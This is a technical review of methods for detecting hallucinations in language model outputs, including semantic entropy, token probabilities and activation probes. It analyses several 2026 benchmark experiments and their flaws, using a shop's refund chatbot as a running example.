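A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. A detector that receives these probabilities can score a response without generating more text. Bouchard and Chauhan note that many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities, though *Absurd World* (2026), a study of reasoning, obtained them for models from OpenAI and Google.

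Perplexity is a common summary. For a response of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean more doubt. Averaging keeps long responses from scoring worse just because of their length, but it can also hide doubt about the one token that matters. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. If 19 tokens instead have a probability of 0.98 and the last, the number of days, has a probability of only 0.2, the perplexity is 1.10, so the sentence with the doubtful number looks slightly safer. An operator can use the least probable token instead of the average, but a rare word can then raise an alarm as easily as a wrong number.

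Token probabilities also reflect wording as much as meaning. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "paris", or between "St" and "Saint", which looks like doubt even though the answer is the same. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), entropy (the spread of the token probabilities) did not distinguish refusals such as "I don't know" from confident correct answers. The signal was inverted for citation requests, so those need an external lookup. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that the average log-probability of a token differed by less than 0.01 between hallucinated and grounded responses.

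P(True), from work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, applies token probabilities to the model's judgement of an answer instead of to the answer's wording. The detector puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "A", whereas stated confidence is a figure the model writes out. This takes one extra pass through the model. The model is still judging its own work, with the same risk as in ChatGPT's verdicts on its own biographies.

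### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with the problem of wording by grouping repeated answers according to meaning. An entailment model compares the answers, and two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other. The detector then measures how widely the answers are spread over the clusters. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is:

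$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose the chatbot, without the policy, answers the question about sale headphones ten times:

| Meaning | Answers | $p_c$ | $-p_c\ln p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns accepted within 30 days | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| No returns of sale items | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Store credit only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The sum is about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language model applications, uses the same cluster sizes for a clinical question and treats the result as evidence of hallucination.

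Thresholds for this score don't carry over between implementations, because implementations rescale it differently. Chaturvedi and colleagues turn the 0.80 into 0.73, which equals 0.80 divided by $\ln 3$, where 3 is the number of clusters. Bouchard and Chauhan divide by the logarithm of the number of answers, which gives 0.35, and subtract this from 1 to get a confidence of 0.65.

The entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it is 0.80 whether the shop sent the customer the majority answer or the lone one about store credit. A rate of agreement would separate the two cases, since six of the other nine answers match the majority answer and none match the one about store credit. The entropy also doesn't identify the correct cluster, which here is the one with two answers.

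The clustering can also go wrong. "Within 30 days if unused" entails "within 30 days", but not the other way round, so a strict test would put these answers in separate clusters and raise the entropy. This will happen more often with longer answers, because one extra detail is enough to break mutual entailment.

This method requires ten full generations, or nine if the delivered answer counts as one of the ten. Comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes another 90 runs of the entailment model, though these are small. The version above needs only the text of the answers, but another version weights the answers by their token probabilities. This is why Li and colleagues classify semantic entropy as a grey-box method, while Bouchard and Chauhan classify it as black-box.

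Now suppose that all ten answers say that the shop accepts returns of sale items. There is one cluster, with $p=1$, and:

$$H=-1\times\ln 1=0$$

The false answer gets the best possible score. This is the main objection to every method described so far, because they all measure a model's uncertainty, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain. This could well happen with the refund question if most shops accept returns of sale items. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only a subset of hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are false answers that are also arbitrary, so another attempt might well produce a different one.

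An entropy of zero is also weaker evidence of certainty than it looks. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer in about 35% of cases ($0.9^{10}$). More samples would expose some of these errors but require more compute.

### How common repeated errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They counted such errors for nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

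On the self-consistent errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors with no variation. Some values are below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors. Methods that don't rely on variation also did worse on the self-consistent errors, which is more informative. For example, the AUROC of P(True) fell by 0.09 to 0.15.

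A model can repeat an error even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in six out of six attempts and changed the prompt in harmless ways, such as by adding a hesitant request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Between 3% and 14% of the answers became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, which had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Under the most natural prompts, 9% to 43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and whether certainty was measured by token probability, the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy. Training a model to follow instructions seems to increase its certainty in these errors. About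 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Common misconceptions are hard to detect for the same reason. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) calculated semantic entropy from five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The average was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones, a difference too small to separate them reliably.

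*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* provides some evidence on the other side. Between 16% and 47% of the wrong outputs, depending on the model, came from cases in which the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. In most of these cases, ten samples would probably include the correct answer at least once, and a detector would find disagreement among them.

These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be combined into a single rate of undetectable errors. They also come from open models answering short factual questions. But confident errors are at least a substantial minority in all of them, and the trend Tan and colleagues found suggests that larger models will still make them.

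### Rephrased questions

A model that answers one wording of a question wrongly may answer another correctly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B by varying the wording of each question, the instructions and the sampling settings, without adding hints. Of the questions that the models had originally answered wrongly, 62% got a correct answer under at least one variation, 36% got a confident wrong answer every time, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at some point. About ten rewordings were enough for stable results.

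Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" for errors that persist through every rewording, but Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change from one attempt to the next. "Persistent errors" is a clearer name for the first kind. The wrong answer can differ each time, so some of the 36% would still show up as disagreement.

A live detector has no answer key, so it can only detect that the answers differ. Even so, rewording the question should help with many of the correctable errors. For the median question of this kind, between 13% and 17% of the rewordings produced the correct answer. If the rewordings were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct answer about 80% of the time. One correct answer would be enough to raise an alarm, although a majority vote would still choose the wrong answer. This method requires ten generations plus writing the rewordings, which another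 model can do.

Checking a response with a different prompt is probably least effective for confident errors, where it is needed most. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors recurred across different prompts more than other errors did. When they measured certainty by semantic entropy, the sets of confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size.

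Allowing the model to say "I don't know" had a larger effect on persistent errors. When Kim and colleagues added a variation of the instructions that permitted this answer, the persistent share fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with some expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because a question counted as uncertain if the model admitted doubt under any one variation, and the customer might have received a plain false answer from another. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the remaining persistent errors, up from 34% before the change, although the detectors differed widely.

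### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether its answer is wrong. In the simplest form it calculates:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer for one token, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), is an early and still competitive example. An operator would train a probe of this type as follows:

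1. Put questions with known answers to the model and save its responses.
2. Label each response right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer.
3. Run the model over each question and response, and record the activations at the last token.
4. Train a classifier on each layer's activations, and keep the layer that works best on questions held back from training.

Labelling the answers is the laborious part of training a probe. Simhi and colleagues used up to 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers for each probe. Other language models usually do the labelling, and they do it well when the answers are short. People who reviewed 300 of the labels in Tan and colleagues' study disagreed with one. A probe is also specific to one model, so a business that changed its model would have to train a new probe.

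Because a probe is trained on these labels, it might catch an error that semantic entropy misses. Somebody had evidence to check the training answers, even though none is available when the customer asks a question, so the classifier can learn any pattern in the activations that tends to accompany wrong answers, including confident ones. But if the model has never encountered the shop's policy, the activations can at best indicate that the model is guessing.

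Repeated errors are less of a problem for probes, but they can still lower a probe's accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained and tested on the same question set had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. Simhi and colleagues found only a small gap between a probe's results on confident errors and on errors in general, whereas methods based on certainty did much worse on confident errors. Raising the share of confident errors in the training data to 65% improved the probe further. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on internal signals detected persistent errors better than correctable ones, while stated uncertainty was least useful for persistent errors.

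The larger worry is whether a probe works on questions unlike those it was trained on. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) attributes the success of simple probes to a shift in one direction between the average activations for right and wrong answers. But that direction differs between datasets, to the point of being perpendicular, so a probe trained on trivia might be of little use for refund questions. Simhi and colleagues found that probes transferred well between different prompts, but the questions in that test came from the same dataset.

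#### Probes for names, dates and numbers

A single verdict from the last token is of limited use when one date in a long response is wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They chose entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

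The labels came from long answers that models wrote to prompts on biography, law, science and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in these answers, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Anything other than "supported" counted as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In texts with planted errors, the procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A probe trained on such labels also learns from the labeling errors.

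The training also accounts for entities that are only partly wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the last two digits. The probe is therefore trained to give a high score to at least one token in a hallucinated entity and a low score to every token in a correct one.

The basic probe needs no extra generation because it uses activations that the model already computes. A stronger version also adjusts the model's weights slightly, which can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to limit this change. For the refund chatbot, an entity probe could flag a wrong number of days. It may be less likely to flag "That includes sale items", which contains no name, date or number, although the probes sometimes flagged broader false claims.

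#### Two probes called DRIFT

Two unrelated probes from 2026 share the name DRIFT. Neither has anything to do with monitoring a system for changes over time.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe uses differences between layers, based on the idea that the way a representation changes from layer to layer may reveal an error. It takes the activations at four depths in the upper part of the network, averages each over the tokens of the response, and calculates the differences between all six pairs of layers. A simple classifier then turns these differences into a probability of hallucination. However, a version that used the same layers without calculating the differences did about as well, so the choice of layers seems to matter more than the differences.

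In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that reads a single middle layer. They suspect that the last layers discard signs of doubt that are not needed for choosing the next word. The probe can run on the question alone, before the model writes anything, and takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed for one token. If the risk looks high, the system can send the question to a stronger model or search for documents instead. To label the training data, GPT-4o compared one answer to each question with a reference answer. Including the answer's activations made the probe more accurate in every test, as one would expect, because a score based only on the question is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

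### A second model

Different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same error. Tan and colleagues used this by giving the question and the finished answer to a second model and training a probe on that model's activations. If $s_1$ is the score from the original model's probe and $s_2$ the score from the second model's, the combined score is:

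$$(1-\lambda)s_1+\lambda s_2$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on held-out data. The combination improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models tested. Even second models with 3 billion parameters helped, and larger ones from a different family helped most. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B and the answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight was 1, so the original model's activations added nothing. The method takes one pass of the second model over the text, while earlier methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra generations.

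Companies that buy access to a closed model can't run a probe on it, because their provider returns text and perhaps token probabilities, but not activations. The provider could run a probe and pass on the score. Otherwise, a company can have an open model read the closed model's answers and run a probe on the open model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text by others, and they published their labelled data for reuse. Gupta and Buscaldi found that the activations of an outside model, even a smaller one, could be used to locate the start of an error at least as well as those of the model that wrote it. Their experiments used answers from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how well a small open model can judge the text of a much stronger closed one. A second model also doesn't help detect errors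 that both models share.

The table gives the extra work that each method adds to a single response, leaving aside the cost of training.

| Method | Access needed | Extra generations or passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | None, or one call if asked afterwards |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | Ten generations in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, plus comparisons |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None |
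| P(True) | Token probabilities | One pass |
| Semantic entropy | Text, with token probabilities optional | Usually five to ten generations, plus comparisons |
| Rephrased questions | Text | About ten generations, plus the rewording |
| Probe on the answering model | Activations | None during generation; one pass if run later |
| Probe on a second model | Activations of the second model | One pass of the second model |

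Operators can combine several scores. Bouchard and Chauhan took a weighted average, with weights tuned on human-graded answers, which usually beat the individual methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined four of their own detectors and found no gain over the best one. A likely reason is that all four used activations from the same layers of the same model, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan combined repeated answers, token probabilities and LLM judges, which are less likely to fail on the same responses.

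## Benchmark experiments on detector accuracy

Papers that introduce a detector usually test it on a few datasets, with their own choice of model, prompts and labels, so their scores are hard to compare. Three experiments from 2026 each gave many detectors the same tests. OpenHalDet covers methods that work without evidence, and SHAM-Bench covers methods that read a source. PARALLAX mostly covers methods based on activations, and much of it deals with flaws in the test data.

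### OpenHalDet: every detector judges the same answers

Li and colleagues gathered 17 datasets of tasks, from trivia and school mathematics to summaries, computer code and tool calls (structured commands to other software). Two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answered every prompt once, then generated five more answers by random sampling for the detectors that need them. GPT-4o-mini compared each first answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers dropped the abstentions and ran 16 detectors on the rest, using the same answers and labels for each.

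The table gives the best AUROC in each access group for answers by Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which detectors did best on average.

| Task | Text only | Token probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Retrieval-augmented answers (RAGTruth prompts) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
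| Scientific theorems | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Tool calls | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Methods with access to activations come first in every row but the last. The comparison slightly favours them because their group has eight entries to pick the best from, while the text-only group has four. The group averages are almost equal, at 0.69 for activations and 0.68 for each of the other two groups. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the activation group has the lowest average.

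Access to a model's activations helps only if the method uses them well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the SAPLMA and PRISM probes each averaged 0.78 over all the datasets, but ICR Probe averaged 0.61, though all three train on labelled answers. SAPLMA was the best detector overall for two of the four models, and MIND was the best for the other two. MIND is a probe that trains without labelled answers, so it would suit a business that has none.

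Among the methods that don't use activations, stated confidence was weak, with averages of 0.58 to 0.64 across the four models. Semantic entropy did no better, at 0.58 to 0.62, and scored below plain perplexity on every model. This isn't quite a fair test of semantic entropy, because Li and colleagues used only five samples and replaced the usual entailment model, which wouldn't run on their software.

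Some scores are based on very few answers. Llama 3.2 3B had only 33 test answers on HumanEval, a collection of programming tasks. Asking the model whether its own code was correct scored 0.87 on these, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.97, and the interval for perplexity ran from 0.30 to 0.77. One detector scored 0.97 for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one document, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because that test set also appears to be small. Every reported score on it is a multiple of 1/128, which would happen if it contained only 64 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, for example eight of each.

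The evaluation also overstates the accuracy of weak detectors. Li and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score from each detector should count as suspicious, which an operator would have to know in advance. None of their results is below 0.5, and under this rule even a detector with no information would have an average result above 0.5.

### Measured cost and speed

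Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on four datasets, with up to 100 answers from each, using Llama 3.2 3B and a single data-centre graphics processor. The times below are averages over the four datasets and include training where a method needs it.

| Method | Time for up to 100 answers | Extra text generated per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 s | None |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 s | None |
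| Stated confidence | 10.9 s | 3 tokens |
| Asking the model if its answer is correct | 174 s | 68 tokens |
| Semantic entropy | 444 s | 224 tokens |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 441 s | 224 tokens |

Generating the five extra answers takes nearly all of the time for the last two methods. Grouping them by meaning and calculating the entropy then takes 74 milliseconds per answer. The published time of 5.1 seconds for SAR, another method that needs five extra answers, is misleading because it can't include generating them.

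On these small samples, the best sampling methods had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 for perplexity and 0.58 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA probably did badly because it had at most 60 training examples (60% of 100 answers). With the full datasets, it averaged 0.75 for the same model. However, a few hundred labels may be enough. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and their own probe, DRIFT, came close to their best accuracy on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples.

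Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured delays on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Extracting the activations took 9.6 milliseconds per prompt. SAPLMA then took another 111 milliseconds, and DRIFT took 1.2 seconds and used 4.2 gigabytes of memory because it works with about 49,000 numbers per response. SelfCheckGPT, with ten extra answers, used about ten minutes of processor time per prompt.

The absolute times depend heavily on the hardware and software. SAPLMA's scoring step took less than a millisecond in one experiment and 111 milliseconds in the other. The ranking of methods by speed is more dependable. It suggests that a shop could run perplexity or a probe on every reply before delivery, but would have to reserve repeated sampling for logged answers or for the few replies that a faster check flags as doubtful.

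### SHAM-Bench: familiar and unfamiliar data

Huang and Lane merged six existing datasets into a collection of 6,461 responses in which people had marked the unsupported words. The responses are answers, summaries, biographies, translations and descriptions of structured records. Each detector received the response along with a source, which GPT-5 retrieved if the original dataset had none.

Three of the seven detectors were the trained checkers MiniCheck, AlignScore and LettuceDetect. A fourth, PsiloQA, was a token-level detector trained on synthetic data. Two more were language models fine-tuned to write out or mark the unsupported spans, one trained on RAGTruth's human annotations and the other, FAVA, on errors inserted into Wikipedia text. The seventh was GPT-5-mini, prompted as a judge.

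Averaged over the six tasks, the model trained on RAGTruth had the highest span-level F1, at 0.52, followed by the judge at 0.50 and LettuceDetect, which also trained on RAGTruth, at 0.48. The scores on individual datasets differ far more:

| Dataset | Model trained on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
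| Mu-SHROOM, answers | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| FAVABench, answers | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Zhou, summaries | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The model trained on RAGTruth scores at most about half as high on every other dataset as it does on RAGTruth. Part of this drop reflects the difficulty of the datasets, since FAVABench and FaithBench are hard for the judge too. Comparing the two on the same data is more informative. The trained model scores 0.26 and 0.29 higher than the judge on RAGTruth, 0.06 to 0.21 lower on three of the other datasets, and slightly higher on FAVABench.

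The judge's scores varied the least of any detector's, ranging from 0.40 to 0.60 across the six tasks. Without reasoning, its average fell to 0.43. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, averaged 0.44 with reasoning. When detectors only had to identify the sentences containing an error, GPT-5-mini had the highest average F1, at 0.69, and LettuceDetect and the model trained on RAGTruth both had 0.64. A judge looks like the safer choice for an organisation that has no labelled examples of its own chatbot's mistakes.

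The high F1 scores on RAGTruth are less impressive than they look because of how the benchmark calculates them. Huang and Lane compute F1 for each response and then average. A response with no annotated error seems to score 1 if the detector also marks nothing, since Qwen3-4B scored 0.13 and 0.67 on error-free responses, where the usual formula can only give zero. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *RAGTruth* that 29% of the collection's answers to questions contain a hallucination. Under this scoring, a detector that never marked anything would get about 0.71 on answers to questions, higher than the judge's 0.60 and not far below LettuceDetect's 0.83.

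The same calculation explains why FAVA scored 0.70 and 0.76 on RAGTruth's answers and summaries but 0.24 on FAVABench, a dataset from its own creators. The two RAGTruth scores are close to what a detector would get by marking nothing. RAGTruth's descriptions of structured records are a better test because about 69% of them contain errors, so marking nothing would score only about 0.31. FAVA scored 0.24 on them, and the model trained on RAGTruth scored 0.65.

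### PARALLAX: the answer key in the prompt

*HaluEval* (2023) introduced one of the most widely used test sets for hallucination detection. It includes 30,000 hallucinated answers, dialogue replies and summaries that a language model wrote on request. Researchers pair each one with a correct version and test whether a detector can tell the two apart.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, a setup called teacher forcing. For the refund question, such a prompt might contain the policy's actual rule on sale items, marked as correct, and the false promise, marked as a hallucination. A method that reads a model's activations on this text therefore has indirect access to the labels.

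To measure how much the wording alone reveals, they built a baseline that uses no language model. It turns each text into a list of word weights by a standard formula, TF-IDF, which gives a high weight to words that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common:

$$s=\cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

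Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. As printed, the formula gives one number for each pair, so to rank single answers the test presumably compares each of them with the reference. A correct answer copied from the reference then scores 1, and a hallucinated one scores less because at least a few words differ. For example, if the reference is "We do not accept returns of sale items", then "We accept returns of sale items" scores lower than a copy of the reference, and the scoring requires no knowledge of shops or of what a model was unsure about.

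This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It needs a reference answer, so it would be useless in a live system, but its results make high scores on these datasets hard to interpret. Two methods based on activations scored 1.00 on HaluEval and DRIFT scored 0.96, and all three could have reached those scores by detecting differences in wording.

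Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this explanation for DRIFT by having the model answer HaluEval's questions with no answers in the prompt. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is the most direct evidence in the study because the questions and the detector stayed the same.

The flaw did not inflate every method's score. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval's prewritten answer pairs, and several other probes were also near chance. The flaw also does not affect tests in which models write new answers to HaluEval's questions. Li and colleagues ran such a test with their four models, and SAPLMA scored between 0.68 and 0.86. Earlier results are suspect mainly where a high score comes from prewritten pairs.

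Researchers still build tests from artificial errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark from November, creates hallucinations by altering true text. It also takes evidence and correct answers from HaluEval and has a language model write false alternatives to those answers. A detector in such a test does not have to see the true and false versions together. But errors that a model makes on request may differ in style from those it makes by accident, which Niu and colleagues gave as a reason for collecting natural errors in RAGTruth.

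#### Scores on freely generated text

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their conclusions mostly on two datasets whose prompts do not contain the answers. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods averaged 0.88 across twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. HaMI, another supervised probe, scored 0.87 on the only model it was tested with. Many other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.70.

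There are several reasons to doubt that the 0.91 would carry over to a live system. The word-similarity baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so the labels can still be predicted fairly well from wording. According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), each of HaluBench's roughly 15,000 entries comes with an answer and a pass or fail label, so the twelve models probably read these answers instead of writing their own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the labels to an LLM judge, but the 2024 paper describes them as human annotations. If an LLM did assign them, the probes may partly have learned to predict its judgments.

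Detectors did much worse on RAGTruth, although only Llama 3.3 70B was tested on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and that none was significantly better than guessing. But their results table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for a probe that measures how much activations vary over ten sampled completions. They don't discuss the 0.78, and they name 0.57 as the best result on the dataset, so one of these figures is probably a mistake. If the 0.78 is correct, activation methods are much more promising on RAGTruth than they conclude.

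Probes also failed when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. DRIFT scored 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench, and 0.31 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth, which is clearly worse than guessing. The same table lists a score of only 0.80 for DRIFT trained and tested on HaluBench, with no explanation of why this differs from the 0.91 in the main results.

### Why results on RAGTruth seem to conflict

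Text checkers do well on RAGTruth, the dataset where these probes fail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on RAGTruth's training set and tested it on the dataset's 2,700 test responses. The model flagged 916 responses, 740 of them correctly, for a precision of 80.8%, a sensitivity of 78.5% and an ordinary F1 of 0.80. Four of five training runs with different random seeds had an F1 between 0.78 and 0.80, but the fifth had 0.41.

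The different metrics cannot account for the gap. The counts imply about 943 hallucinated and 1,757 sound responses in the test set, so the 176 false alarms amount to a specificity of 90%. For a detector that only answers yes or no, AUROC equals the mean of sensitivity and specificity if ties count as half:

$$\frac{0.785+0.900}{2}\approx 0.84$$

On the same scale, DRIFT and SAPLMA scored 0.47 and 0.46.

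Some of the accuracy measured for detectors comes from the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined the responses that Llama-2 7B wrote for RAGTruth. The model hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of structured records, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that labels every description hallucinated and every other response sound has an AUROC of 0.71, although it ignores the content of the response. ReDeEP, a leading activation-based method at the time, scored 0.73 on all the tasks together but 0.40 to 0.64 within each one. A simple probe could also identify the task perfectly from the activations.

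The text checker's 0.84 probably benefits from this shortcut too, since 578 of its 916 flags were on descriptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes seem not to have had this shortcut. They describe their 500 responses as news and question answering, and 31% are hallucinated, which is close to the rate for RAGTruth's answers and summaries but well below the 43% for the whole collection. Their probes therefore faced a harder test, and it is fairer to compare their results with scores within single tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes had a modest but better-than-chance AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks.

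Another difference is whether the probed model wrote the responses:

| Experiment | Who wrote the responses | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text checker in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Six models from 2023 | About 15,000 responses with marked errors | About 0.84, all tasks |
| SAPLMA and DRIFT in Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Probably the same six models | 400 labelled responses | 0.46 and 0.47 |
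| Linear probes in Dubanowska and colleagues | The probed model | Part of 2,965 responses | 0.64 to 0.69, single tasks |
| Best probe for each model in Li and colleagues | The probed model | New responses labelled by GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 to 0.84 |

None of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's twelve models produced RAGTruth's responses, which came from six other models. Llama 3.3 70B was therefore processing other models' text, and its activations would not show whether the model that generated a response had been uncertain. The probes in the last two rows were applied to a model's own responses and did better. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Obeso and colleagues trained probes that could detect errors in other models' text. The last row also uses different labels, and its result may partly reflect the task shortcut.

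Training probably matters more. The text checker learned from roughly 15,000 responses with word-level labels, and training adjusted the model itself. The probes in PARALLAX had 400 responses with a single label each, and could use only what the unchanged model's activations contained. Only about 4% of the words in RAGTruth's test answers are hallucinated, so DRIFT's averaging over the whole response could easily dilute the signal.

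Both kinds of method had some access to the source, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave the model the full prompt, which presumably included the retrieved passages. But the text checker was trained to compare a response with its source, while a general model's training does not require it to represent the result of that comparison in a form that a simple probe can read.

No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would give a text checker and a probe the same responses, labels and amount of training data, separately for each task. Until such a test is done, a shop that can give a checker its refund policy has little reason to rely on activations instead. Probes trained on RAGTruth are also a poor choice for other material. Dubanowska and colleagues found that activation methods developed on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions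 about short passages.

### From benchmark scores to a live system

The responses in these benchmarks are older than the detectors. RAGTruth's responses, which make up 41% of SHAM-Bench, come from models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. The Zhou dataset supplies another 38%, much of it written by systems that predate large language models. Huang and Lane acknowledge that these systems' errors differ significantly from those of modern models.

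Weaker models also produce most of the errors in RAGTruth. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates in RAGTruth's question-answering part ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2 7B. Niu and colleagues count only 48 answers by GPT-4 among the roughly 1,700 that contain an error. A detector could miss all 48 and lose less than three percentage points of sensitivity. It could also gain accuracy by recognising the style of the weaker models, just as it can by recognising the task. RAGTruth has the fewest examples of the errors that matter most to a business whose chatbot runs on a strong model.

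The labels are another source of uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini labels the responses in OpenHalDet, and it may count a correct answer as a hallucination if the reference answers don't include it. Li and colleagues describe these labels as a scalable substitute for human judgement. Human labels are also imperfect, since annotators often disagree about what counts as an error.

Several test sets probably contain far more hallucinations than live traffic. Half of the examples that Hussain and Kantarcioglu took from HaluEval and HaluBench are hallucinated. By contrast, annotators for *HaluEval* found hallucinations in 977 (19.5%) of 5,000 real ChatGPT responses to general questions. Precision and F1 from such sets are therefore likely to be too high for live traffic, though AUROC isn't affected. The tests in OpenHalDet also leave out responses in which the chatbot says it doesn't know, which a live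 detector would have to handle.

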